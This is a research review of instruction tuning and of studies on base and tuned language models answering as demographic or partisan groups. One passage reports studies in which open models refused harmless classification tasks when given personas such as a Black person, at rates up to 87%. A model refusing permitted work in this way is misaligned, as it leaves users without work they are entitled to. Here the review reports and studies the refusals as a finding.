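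The researchers checked 50 of LIMA's responses themselves and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements. 16 of 20 responses to prompts unlike anything in the training data also did, so the model had learned more than the specific tasks it was shown. It did less well where it had few or no relevant examples. Only 13 of the 1,000 training examples dealt with harmful requests, and LIMA responded safely to 6 of 10 prompts with malicious intent. Its multi-turn conversations were coherent without any training on dialogues, but adding 30 dialogues improved them greatly.

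Zhou and colleagues did not include the untuned LLaMA in these comparisons, so the results measure how good the tuned model was but not how much the 1,000 well-chosen examples had changed it. Each example also showed the model that a response follows an instruction.

### Training without instructions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted every instruction from LIMA's data and trained two 7-billion-parameter base models on the responses alone, a method they call *response tuning*. The models learned what an assistant's responses look like but got no information about which response belongs to which instruction.

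At test time, the models did receive instructions, in a simple chat format. A language model compared their outputs, with a correction for length, to those of the same base model after normal instruction tuning on the full data. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Responses only | 43.3% | 43.7% |

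Fewer than 10% of the training responses begin by restating the instruction, which could have taught the model how responses relate to instructions. With these restatements removed, OLMo's win rate was still 43.3%. The chat format's "user" and "assistant" labels could also have helped, but with A and B as labels instead, the response-tuned Llama still won 41.8% of the time.

The link between instructions and responses must therefore come from pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues tested for it directly by taking two instructions with their responses and checking whether a model gives the right response a higher probability than the other one:

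p(right response | instruction) > p(other response | instruction)

The Llama base model identified the fitting response 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% after instruction tuning. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% before tuning and 74.3% after. Guessing would give 50%. By this measure, instruction tuning did not improve the models' ability to identify the fitting response.

#### Why making responses more likely is enough

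A base model can rank responses correctly and still never write one, because some other kind of text is more probable than any response. Suppose that training multiplies the probability of a text y by a factor w(y) that takes no account of the instruction x:

p(y | x) after training = w(y) × p(y | x) before training / Z(x)

Here Z(x) rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The figures in this example are invented.

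| What follows the instruction | Before training | Factor w | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right response | 2% | 500 | 87% |
| A response to some other instruction | 0.1% | 500 | 4% |
| More questions, repetition or other text | 97.9% | 1 | 9% |

The right response was 20 times as likely as a wrong one before training, and it still is afterwards. Training has only made responses in general more likely than other text, but that is enough for the model to usually answer correctly. Real fine-tuning may also change the ratio between right and wrong responses, but response tuning can hardly change it much, since it never shows the model an instruction.

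Hewitt and colleagues showed how simple the factor can be by writing one by hand. At each step, they multiplied Llama-2-7B's next-token probabilities by those of a small program with three rules. The rules make the end-of-text token gradually more likely, penalize tokens already used in the response, and change the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens, such as "I", "We" and the bracket that opens a chat label. None of the rules depends on the instruction. With all three, the base model's win rate rose from 2.4% to 24.4%. Removing the end-of-text rule reduced the win rate the most, to 10.4%.

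#### What this leaves unexplained

Hewitt and colleagues tested whether tuning works only by making text like the training responses more likely. If so, a model trained on poems should write poems for every request. They trained their models on five narrow tasks and again compared the results with normal instruction tuning.

| Training task | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B-Feb2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
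| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The model trained on poems answered in ordinary prose when asked how the US states got their names. Models trained on mathematics problems solved new ones in the style of their training data, but their answers to most other requests showed only small traces of that style, such as ending with four hash signs and a number. The hand-written rules offer a partial explanation, which is that very different kinds of training may all reduce repetition and teach the model to stop, and this is enough for it to give ordinary answers.

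Chess doesn't fit this explanation well. Models trained on chess games replied to almost everything, including the question about state names, with a chess game. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened because chess games begin in so few ways, but they did not test the idea.

The win rates also set a fairly low bar. The opponent was a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples, and a model can win a quarter of the time while giving many poor answers. The researchers printed three sample answers from the rule-based model and considered only one, on the rules of kickball, really good. The unlocking claim is therefore strong for the basic step of answering the request, but weaker for holding a long conversation or handling harmful requests, where relevant examples clearly improved LIMA and the models with URIAL.

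### The Assistant Axis

If tuning mostly selects behavior that a base model already has, the base model should contain some trace of the assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trace in a model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers the network computes at each token.

They began with three tuned models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and trickster. It also answered the questions as its normal self. The researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the responses in each role, keeping only responses that actually fitted the role. The axis is the difference between two averages:

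Assistant Axis = average activation as the default Assistant − average activation across all fully played roles

A new response's position on the axis is how far its activations point in this direction. The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differ most from each other, without using the default Assistant. In all three models, this direction was close to the Assistant Axis, with roles such as consultant and reviewer at one end and bard and ghost at the other.

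Researchers can change a model's behavior by adding or subtracting a multiple of the axis while the model writes, which they call *steering*. In one example, they told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name. It normally answered as Qwen, a language model, but when they steered it away from the Assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

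Gemma's base model is also public, so Lu and colleagues could compare it with the tuned version. They had the base model read the tuned model's responses and repeated the analysis on the base model's activations. The main directions along which roles differed were nearly identical in the two models, which shows that the base model already distinguishes these roles in much the same way. But because the base model was reading the tuned model's text, the result doesn't show how often it would produce such text itself.

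In a second experiment, the researchers took the axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. Since base models don't reliably answer questions, each one continued an unfinished sentence, such as "My job is to" or "I would describe myself as", 400 times at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant led to completions with more therapists and consultants, fewer people with a religious or spiritual purpose, and more self-descriptions such as "friendly" and "helpful".

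Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant comes mainly from helpful human characters the base model has learned, and acquires other traits, such as being an AI, during post-training. This conclusion agrees with the persona selection model. Their results are weaker evidence about instruction following, because a model can represent a helpful consultant and still continue a bare request with another request. The experiment didn't test whether steering makes a base model more likely to answer.

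Other comparisons of matched base and tuned models also find much the same internal features in both. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that breaks activations down into separate features, trained so that only a few are active at a time. According to Marks and colleagues, autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on its tuned version, and one of their examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is consistent with tuning mostly changing when a model uses its features, though tuning could also teach new ways of combining them.

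### Instructions in the pretraining of recent models

All this evidence would be weaker if the base models had already seen instruction-tuning data during pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues raise this concern, noting that including such data was becoming common by 2024. They could not rule it out for Llama-2-7B, so they also used OLMo-7B-Feb2024, whose developers had not deliberately included any. The two models gave similar results, so response tuning doesn't seem to depend on instruction data in pretraining.

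The same developer, the Allen Institute for AI, trained its later OLMo 2 models differently. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes their second stage of pretraining, on specialized data, which developers call *midtraining*. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), this data includes 17 billion tokens from an enlarged version of FLAN's training data. Each model trained on a sample of the midtraining data.

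*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for the next generation. After up to 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, the model trains on 100 billion tokens with the following mix.

| Midtraining data for Olmo 3 | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-style instructions and responses (from Tülu 3) | 1.1 billion | 1.1% |
| Research tasks written as instructions (FLAN) | 5.0 billion | 5.0% |
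| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 billion | 13.9% |
| Written-out reasoning | 8.3 billion | 8.3% |
| Mathematics, code, web pages and scientific papers | 71.6 billion | 71.6% |

The first row is data that the institute created for the supervised fine-tuning of Tülu 3. Olmo 3 Base, though called a base model, therefore trained on what had been post-training data a year earlier. Ettinger and colleagues say they included instructions and reasoning to prepare the model for post-training.

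The first two rows make up only about 0.1% of the model's training tokens, but that is still 6.1 billion tokens, about 8,000 times as many as in LIMA's entire training set. The chat-style data alone comes to 1.45 million documents, compared with 12,725 prompts in InstructGPT's supervised stage. A small share of the training data can therefore contain a lot of instruction-tuning data, which is another reason to distrust arguments like OpenAI's that rely on percentages.

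The format of this data may matter as much as the amount. After comparing two formats in small training runs, the developers replaced the special tokens that mark the speakers in a chat with blank lines between messages. This part of Olmo 3's data therefore looks like ordinary text in which a paragraph with a request is followed by a paragraph with a response. GPT-3, by contrast, often predicted that a request on its own would be followed by more requests.

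Alibaba has published less detail about its Qwen models. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the pretraining data contained 36 trillion tokens. Earlier Qwen models generated trillions of these, in formats that included textbooks, questions with answers, and instructions. The report doesn't list how many were instructions. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar practice in midtraining, where an instruction-tuned model generated questions and answers about web pages and served as the teacher for programming tasks with many steps. A base model trained this way learns partly from the outputs of a tuned assistant.

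### How recent base models handle bare instructions

The clearest sign of change comes from Zhao and colleagues, who tested base models without any examples or description of an assistant. Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.52 and 6.25 out of 10 on first questions. With URIAL they scored about 7, and their official tuned versions scored 8.06 and 8.27. There is no GPT-3 score on this test, but GPT-3 had largely failed on the everyday instructions in *Self-Instruct*.

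The sampling settings account for part of the good result. Zhao and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely token, after making tokens that had already appeared less likely. When they sampled more randomly, the Mistral base model did much worse, while its tuned version hardly changed. This fits the idea that tuning shifts probability towards responses. The base model's most likely continuation may already be an answer while much of the remaining probability is on other kinds of text, so any random choice could turn the output into something other than an answer. GPT-3 might also have done somewhat better with these settings, since it often repeated itself.

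Behavior also varies a good deal between base models, as Liu and colleagues found with mathematics questions. Including instruction data in midtraining doesn't guarantee that a model will answer a question. The small OLMo 2 model that rambled before fine-tuning had presumably seen FLAN data too.

Standard benchmark scores don't establish how well the newest base models follow instructions. In *Qwen3 Technical Report*, 13 of the 15 tests for base models put worked examples in the prompt, which would hide any difficulty with instructions given without examples. Olmo 3 allows a more direct test because Ettinger and colleagues released the model from the end of each training stage. Researchers could give the same instructions, without examples, to the versions from before and after midtraining and count how many each one answers. Any difference would reflect the whole midtraining mix, including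 the mathematics and the synthetic questions, so isolating the effect of the instruction data would require another training run without it.

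## Do GPT-2 and GPT-3 answer differently when the prompt names a group?

GPT-3 does, even without instruction tuning. The evidence for GPT-2 is much weaker. When the prompt named a political party, the smallest GPT-2 barely beat a rule that always gives the same answer. After further training on partisan tweets, the same model gave clearly partisan answers.

Four studies from 2022 and 2023 tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 with prompts that named parties, sexes, religions and other groups. Most of the prompts that worked on base models were openings of a text, such as "As a Democrat, I think" or a short autobiography, rather than commands. The studies measured different things, from which party prefers a politician to the full distribution of answers to a poll question, so a model can do well in one study and badly in another.

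### Which party likes whom?

*COMMUNITYLM* (Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues, 2022) used an April 2020 survey of 3,080 adults by the American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic project that surveys US voters. People rated 16 public figures and 14 groups or institutions from 0 to 100. For example, Democrats gave Joe Biden an average of 66.5, and Republicans gave him 24.4. The model had to predict which party rated each of the 30 items higher.

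The researchers gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "As a Democrat, I think Joe Biden is the", and had it write 1,000 continuations. They did the same with "As a Republican". A separate program scored each continuation as negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1), and the party with the higher average score counted as the model's answer. They tried four versions of the prompt, which ended at different words.

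| Accuracy (%) | Name only | Name + "is" | Name + "is a" | Name + "is the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, party named in the prompt | 74.0 | 72.0 | 75.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-3 Curie, party named in the prompt | 83.3 | 93.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-2 trained on one party's tweets, no party named | 84.7 | 96.0 | 91.3 | 97.3 |

The GPT-2 figures are averages of five runs. Because of the cost, the researchers ran GPT-3 only once.

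Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the 30 items, so always answering "Democrat" would score 70%. GPT-2 beat that score by only about two items with its best prompt and by less than one item with its worst. Scoring the continuations with a different sentiment program gave similar results.

Jiang and colleagues preferred a measure called weighted F1, which penalizes a model for neglecting the rarer answer. F1 combines two fractions for each answer: how often the model is right when it gives that answer (precision), and how many of the cases it finds (recall). For a program that always answers "Democrat", these are 0.7 and 1, so

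F1 for "Democrat" = 2 × 0.7 × 1 / (0.7 + 1) = 0.82

F1 for "Republican" = 0

Weighted F1 = 0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.58

GPT-2 scored between 0.65 and 0.75, which means it identified some of the items that Republicans liked more. Naming the party therefore had a small effect on its answers.

Curie, the second-largest GPT-3 base engine, got 25 of the 30 items right with three of the prompts and 28 with the fourth. With the fourth prompt, it was wrong only on the items about Asian people and the public health official Anthony Fauci, both among the five on which the parties' ratings were closest. Each item is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a single run isn't enough to show that one wording is better than another. Curie's lowest score was still higher than GPT-2's best.

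#### Training on a party's tweets

For the third row of the table, the researchers collected tweets from people who followed several politicians of one party and none of the other. They trained one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets from Democrats and another on the same number from Republicans, using ordinary next-token training with no instructions or example responses. The prompts no longer named a party, because each model had been trained on only one party's tweets. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most likely next word was "hero" (10.4%), while the Republican model's was "liar" (3.0%).

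The best prompt scored 97.3%, but the models copied much of their output. With that prompt, 65% of the Republican model's continuations and 70% of the Democratic model's appeared in the training tweets. A much simpler program, which looked up tweets by surname or keyword and averaged their sentiment, scored 93.3%, the same as Curie's best prompt. The tweets also didn't always match the views of party members in general. Both models rated the Democratic candidate Andrew Yang highly, although Republicans in the survey gave him only 29 out of 100.

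Jiang and colleagues also trained a single GPT-2 on tweets from both parties and again named the party in the prompt. Accuracy fell to between 38% and 53%, well below that of the original GPT-2. The training data included plenty of text from each party, so missing data can't explain the low accuracy.

The researchers suspect that the opposing sentiments in the tweets canceled out. Another possible reason, based on the document-type explanation, is that Democrats rarely begin a tweet with "As a Democrat, I think", so the phrase would give the model little evidence of whose tweets to imitate. People who do write it may be about to disagree with their party. On either explanation, a party label in the prompt can fail to make the model answer like a member of that party, even though the training text contained the information needed.

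### Biographies and votes

A prompt can also describe the speaker in much more detail than a party label does. In *Out of One, Many* (2022), Argyle, Busby and colleagues turned the survey answers of thousands of Americans into short first-person biographies, with sentences such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican. Racially, I am white." They gave each biography to GPT-3 and called the set of simulated people a "silicon sample".

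In their appendix, they call the engine Davinci, with no "text-" prefix, and refer readers to the original GPT-3 paper for details. They don't say outright that it was the base model, but it almost certainly was. The outputs support this. After giving four words to describe a party, as the biography required, GPT-3 often continued into an essay, for example about why the speaker was not a Democrat. An instruction-tuned engine would usually have stopped after the four words.

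#### How the simulated people voted

The main test used ANES surveys from the 2012, 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. Each biography gave up to ten facts about a person: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether they discussed politics, feelings about the American flag, and state. The last two were not yet available for 2020. The text ended with words such as "In 2016, I voted for".

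The researchers read GPT-3's next-token probabilities instead of sampling continuations. They added up the probabilities for each candidate, counting "Trump", "Donald" and "Republican", for example, as the same vote. They then rescaled the two totals to add up to 1.

| Republican share of the vote | GPT-3 | ANES respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Mitt Romney, 2012 | 0.391 | 0.404 |
| Donald Trump, 2016 | 0.432 | 0.477 |
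| Donald Trump, 2020 | 0.472 | 0.412 |

GPT-3's simulated vote was close to the real respondents' vote for the 2012 election but less close for the 2020 election, which took place after its training data ended. In 2020, Joe Biden led by 17.6 percentage points among the real respondents and by 5.6 among the simulated ones.

An overall share can be right by luck if mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Argyle and colleagues therefore also compared GPT-3's prediction for each biography with the real person's vote, counting any probability above 0.5 as a Republican vote. Their main measure was the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each yes-or-no answer as coming from a hidden continuous scale and estimates how closely the two scales agree. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means none.

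| Voters | Correlation, 2012 | Correlation, 2016 | Correlation, 2020 | Same vote, 2016 | Cohen's kappa, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 87% | 0.73 |
| Strong partisans | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 97% | 0.95 |
| Independents who lean to a party | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 87% | 0.74 |
| Weak partisans | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 74% | 0.46 |
| Pure independents | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 62% | 0.25 |
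| Conservatives | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 86% | 0.66 |
| Moderates | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 78% | 0.52 |
| Liberals | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 95% | 0.25 |
| White voters | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Black voters | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 96% | 0.51 |
| Hispanic voters | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 90% | 0.73 |

The correlations for men, women and each of four age groups were all between 0.90 and 0.96.

The last column corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

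kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-3's answers matched the 2016 votes of 95% of liberals, but nearly all liberals voted for Hillary Clinton. A kappa of 0.25 implies that chance agreement was about 93%, so the biographies added little within this group. The 70% score for always answering "Democrat" has the same problem. Over the whole sample, where the vote was more evenly split, a kappa of 0.73 is a real success.

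The success is less surprising when the biography states the person's party, because GPT-3 can predict a strong Republican's vote mostly by identifying the Republican candidate. Party gives no such hint for pure independents, and GPT-3 predicted their 2020 votes hardly better than chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that independents' votes are hard for anyone to predict, because independents tend to know less about politics and to be more torn between the candidates.

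They also removed parts of the 2016 biographies to see which ones mattered. Party was more useful than ideology, and with no biography, the predictions were no better than chance. When they removed both party and ideology, the other eight facts together still predicted votes better than any one of them alone. These results, published only as a chart, suggest that GPT-3 combined several facts about a person and did more than match a party to its candidate.

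#### Word lists and interviews

Two other tests in the paper looked at more than votes. In the first, GPT-3 listed four words describing Democrats and Republicans, using biographies based on 2,107 people who had done the same task. Other people then guessed whether each list's author was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. They were right about 60% of the time for lists by real people and 53% for GPT-3's, compared with 33% for random guessing. GPT-3's lists therefore reflected the party of the person in the biography, though less clearly than the real lists did. The readers could not tell which lists came from a computer, judging 61.7% of the real lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's to be human.

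The other test used a prompt written as an interview. An interviewer asked up to twelve questions about the person's background, politics and vote. The prompt included the real person's answers to all but the last question, which GPT-3 then answered. The interview format led it to reply briefly and in the words of the listed options, which base models often fail to do when given a question on its own.

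The researchers then checked whether answers that went together among real people, such as party and vote, also went together in GPT-3's output. They measured this with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Across all pairs of questions, the average difference in V between GPT-3 and the survey was 0.026. Positive and negative differences partly cancel, so individual pairs could differ by more.

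### "As women, we are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) tested whether models write more kindly about "us" than about "them". They prompted base models with "We are" and "They are", collected 1,000 usable sentences from each prompt, and used a program to label each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

They compared the two sets using odds. If a share p of the sentences is positive, the odds of a positive sentence are p / (1 − p). One measure of bias is then

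ingroup solidarity = odds that a "we" sentence is positive / odds that a "they" sentence is positive

A value above 1 means that the model favors "we". A second measure, outgroup hostility, similarly compares how often "they" and "we" sentences are negative. The published figures also adjust for sentence length and word variety. The smallest GPT-2 scored 2.53 for solidarity and 2.34 for hostility.

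In a side experiment with this model only, the researchers used prompts that named a group, such as "As women, we are" and "As women, they are". The other groups were men, Republicans, Democrats and Cambridge students. The results were consistent with those from prompts that named no group.

This test can't show that GPT-2 ignores the group's name, because it measures a ratio between two sets of sentences, and a change that affects both sets can leave the ratio the same. The figures in this example are invented.

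| Prompt | Positive "we" sentences | Positive "they" sentences | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group named | 60% | 40% | 2.25 |
| Group named | 36% | 20% | 2.25 |

Naming the group has made the sentences much less positive, yet the ratio hasn't moved. The sentences could also be about completely different topics.

Another problem is that "they" usually refers to other people in "They are" but to the women themselves in "As women, they are". The second wording no longer describes an outgroup, so the comparison is between women speaking about themselves and someone else describing women.

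Even a model that simulated every group perfectly might give the same ratio for each, because women, men, Democrats and Republicans may all favor their own side about equally. A better test of whether the group's name affects what GPT-2 writes would compare its continuations of "As women, we are" and "As men, we are". If a classifier could tell the two sets apart with the prompts removed, the name must have had an effect. Comparing the continuations with what real women and men write would then show whether GPT-2 simulated each group accurately.

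#### More partisan training

Hu and colleagues also trained models from the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on the partisan tweets that Jiang and colleagues collected. BLOOMZ is an instruction-tuned version of BLOOM. The following figures combine all three families.

| Measure | Before training on tweets | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ingroup solidarity | 1.86 | 4.61 |
| Outgroup hostility | 1.82 | 6.50 |

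After training on Republican tweets, the smallest GPT-2 completed "They are" with "the evil Democrats who have failed America."

To test what caused the change, the researchers retrained this model after removing every positive sentence about "we" and every negative one about "they". The biases fell to about their original level or below, so the content of the tweets caused the change, not further training itself. Like the earlier study, this shows that even the smallest GPT-2 can adopt a party's way of writing when trained on text from that party.

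### Poll answers for 22 groups

Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers with the full range of opinion in a group. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. To measure steerability, they chose 22 groups, defined by party, religion, race, income and other traits, and 500 questions on which groups often disagree.

They scored how well a model's answer distribution matched a group's with the Wasserstein distance, W. This is the average number of steps along the answer scale by which one set of answers has to move to become the other. For a question with N options,

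alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

A score of 1 is a perfect match. For every question, they kept whichever of their three forms of persona prompt (survey answer, biography or instruction to pretend) gave the best match, and then averaged over the questions:

steerability = average over questions of the highest alignment among the three forms

The table gives the scores for seven of the groups. Ada and davinci are base models, and the "text-" engines are tuned.

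| Group | ada | davinci | text-ada-001 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.736 | 0.772 | 0.817 | 0.767 |
| Republicans | 0.821 | 0.832 | 0.757 | 0.764 | 0.812 | 0.748 |
| Liberals | 0.820 | 0.828 | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.824 | 0.773 |
| Conservatives | 0.836 | 0.845 | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.798 | 0.748 |
| Black people | 0.842 | 0.858 | 0.738 | 0.762 | 0.809 | 0.755 |
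| Atheists | 0.786 | 0.807 | 0.721 | 0.749 | 0.817 | 0.756 |
| People who did not finish high school | 0.865 | 0.877 | 0.757 | 0.763 | 0.803 | 0.732 |

Davinci scored highest of these six engines for 21 of the 22 groups. The exception was atheists, whom text-davinci-002 matched slightly better. If a model needed instruction tuning to answer for a group, the tuned engines should have scored higher than davinci.

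#### Why text-davinci-003 scored low

Even without a persona in the prompt, text-davinci-003 usually gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, while real groups are rarely so united. On contentious topics, its answers were closest to what liberals and moderates would say if everyone in each group gave that group's most common answer. For example, its answers showed over 99% approval of Joe Biden.

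This greatly lowers the alignment score. For example, 40% of a group might choose the first of four options, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the last.

| Model's answers | W | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 100% on the group's most common answer | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| 25% on each option | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The first model gives the group's most common answer but misses the disagreement within the group. The second uses no information about the group, yet scores much higher. So text-davinci-003 could score low even if it interprets the word "Democrat" correctly. A low score still makes its answers a poor substitute for a survey, which needs to show how many people disagree.

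#### How much did davinci respond to the group?

Davinci's high scores are weak evidence that it used the group's name, because a base model that spreads its probability over the options can score well for any group. Ada, the smallest engine, scored 0.831 for Democrats, even though Santurkar and colleagues found that naming a group in the prompt did not generally bring ada's answers closer to that group's.

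Most of the other models, including davinci, matched groups somewhat better with a persona prompt. Part of this improvement could come from choosing the best of three prompts for every question. If the three prompts produced alignments of 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88 that differed only by chance, the recorded alignment would be 0.88 rather than the average of 0.84.

Some of the improvement may also come from the format. In a separate check, the researchers preceded each question with a general request to read it carefully and choose one option, without naming any group.

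| Alignment with people aged 18 to 29 | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.796 | 0.766 |
| General request added | 0.837 | 0.767 |
| General request and an example of the format | 0.844 | 0.755 |

Davinci's answers moved closer to those of young adults, although the prompt contained nothing about age. The survey-answer form of the persona prompt also includes an answered question, so it could have helped davinci in the same way.

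A more direct test would have the model answer as a Democrat and then as a Republican, and compare each set of answers with the real answers of both parties. If each set is closer to the answers of the party named in the prompt, naming the party has changed the model's answers in the expected direction. Steerability compares each set only with the answers of the group named in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the model's answers are closer to that group's than to the other's.

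### What size, prompt style and tuning explain

Larger models probably respond better to a group's name, but the evidence is mixed. Curie clearly did better than GPT-2 with identical prompts, but its training data ran to October 2019, while GPT-2's ended in 2017. Some of the politicians in the survey, such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, became nationally known only after 2017, so GPT-2 may have done worse partly because it lacked information about them. Jiang and colleagues also tested only the smallest of the four GPT-2 models, and the largest has about twelve times as many parameters.

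In the test on votes, Argyle and colleagues compared five families of models and found that the largest did very well. But a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters came close to GPT-3, which has 175 billion, so size is not the only thing that matters. Size hardly affected the preference for "we" over "they". Ingroup solidarity was 2.53 for the smallest GPT-2, 2.20 for the largest and 1.96 for davinci.

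The effect of prompt style is harder to judge. GPT-3's best results came from prompts written as biographies and interviews, so a base model can answer for a group without a command, though a command might also have worked. Those prompts also contained up to eleven facts about a person, while "As a Democrat, I think" contains one, so the amount of information may matter as much as the style. Santurkar and colleagues used an instruction to pretend alongside two document-style prompts, but their score combines all three, so it doesn't show which worked best on davinci.

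Davinci predicted most votes correctly without instruction tuning, so tuning was not necessary for group-specific answers. The low scores of the tuned OpenAI engines suggest that tuning makes such answers worse, but this is uncertain because these engines also differ from davinci in other ways. For example, text-davinci-002 started from code-davinci-002 rather than davinci.

The results for AI21 Labs' models show the opposite pattern. Its j1-grande-v2-beta, a tuned version of j1-grande, scored slightly higher than the original for both conservatives (0.852 against 0.840) and liberals (0.838 against 0.829). The effect of tuning may therefore depend on how a developer does it. This comparison is also uncertain, because j1-grande may itself have had some tuning. Studies from 2025 and 2026 use matched pairs, which make the effect of tuning easier to isolate.

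## What happens when an instruction-tuned model is told to speak for a group?

Most instruction-tuned models now accept the role and answer as the person described, but their answers may not resemble the group's. Researchers can check whether naming the group changes the output, whether the change brings it closer to what members of the group say, and whether the outputs vary as much as the members' own answers.

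A model can pass some of these checks and fail others. Suppose 80% of Democrats worry a great deal about gun violence, and a model with no persona gives that answer 60% of the time. When told to answer as a Democrat, it gives that answer every time. The output has changed in the right direction, but it is still 20 points off and no longer reflects the Democrats who worry less.

### Does the model accept the role?

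In 2023, a model's response often depended on the wording of the prompt. Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, used six prompts to ask OpenAI's models for descriptions of people from 15 combinations of race and gender. The phrase "language model" appeared in 67% to 100% of ChatGPT's outputs for four of the prompts and in none for the other two. It was usually part of a disclaimer that describing someone by race promotes stereotypes.

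In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) told 16 open models to act as one of 15 personas, such as a Black person or a Muslim, and counted how often they refused harmless classification tasks. The models refused most often when asked to rate how offensive a text is.

| Earlier model | Refusals | Later model | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 87.4% | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% |
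| Qwen1.5-32B | 17.3% | Qwen2.5-32B | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.2% | Gemma-2-9B | 13.2% |

Refusals nearly disappeared in the Llama and Qwen families but rose in Gemma. Llama-2-13B refused about 75% of the time even without a persona, whereas adding a persona caused nearly all the refusals by Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma-2-9B.

Refusal rates also varied by persona. Averaged over models and tasks, the rate was 14.7% for the persona of a Black person and 4.3% for that of a man. A researcher who discards refusals would end up with too few simulated Black respondents.

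More recent commercial models do take on sensitive roles. Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Coherence*, had GPT-5.4 and other models fill in a questionnaire about abortion stigma for 627 invented women who had had abortions. But filling in a questionnaire requires less than freely describing "a White man", and the study did not repeat the prompts that ChatGPT had refused.

### A changed answer is not a better answer

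Beck and colleagues ran the largest early study of how much personas change a tuned model's output. They had 17 instruction-tuned models label texts for toxicity, hate speech, sentiment or stance as a person with a given demographic profile would. For each text, they compared the majority label across several profiles with the label the model gave when the prompt included no profile.

The profiles changed up to 80% of the labels from the 2.8-billion-parameter Dolly-V2, the most of any model. No change was consistent across all the models, which suggests that the changes depended more on the model than on how people of a given background read a text. Models whose labels changed more did not become more accurate.

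Rewording the prompt could also change many labels. When Beck and colleagues paraphrased the instruction but kept the profile the same, OPT-IML, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, changed 35% of its labels on one dataset. A study therefore has to compare a persona's effect with that of a paraphrase to show that the persona matters.

Two of the seven datasets include the background of each person who labeled a text, so the model's label can be compared with that person's. Adding the person's correct profile to the prompt raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 43% to 44% on toxicity and from 34% to 37% on sentiment. OPT-IML gained three and four points, respectively. Random guessing would score about 20%, so the models could do part of the task, but the profile added little.

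### Tests against survey answers

Newer studies have compared personas with real survey respondents. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) uses US data from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and values. The researchers gave two chat models up to eight attributes of each respondent: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. Each model then answered 31 of the survey's questions as that person.

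They included two useful controls. One was the same prompt without the description, and the other was random guessing. They scored exact matches and also gave partial credit for near misses on questions with ordered options:

partial credit = 1 − |model's answer − real answer| / (number of options − 1)

On a question with five options, an answer one step away from the real one earns 0.75.

| | Exact matches | Average with partial credit |
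|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 27.3% | 0.537 |
| Llama-2-13B, no persona | 37.0% | 0.621 |
| Llama-2-13B, persona | 36.6% | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-4B, no persona | 39.1% | 0.627 |
| Qwen3-4B, persona | 39.8% | 0.627 |

Both models clearly beat random guessing, but neither model's overall scores differed significantly between prompts with and without information about the respondent. Without the no-persona control, readers could easily have mistaken the 39.8% for evidence that Qwen3-4B was simulating individual people.

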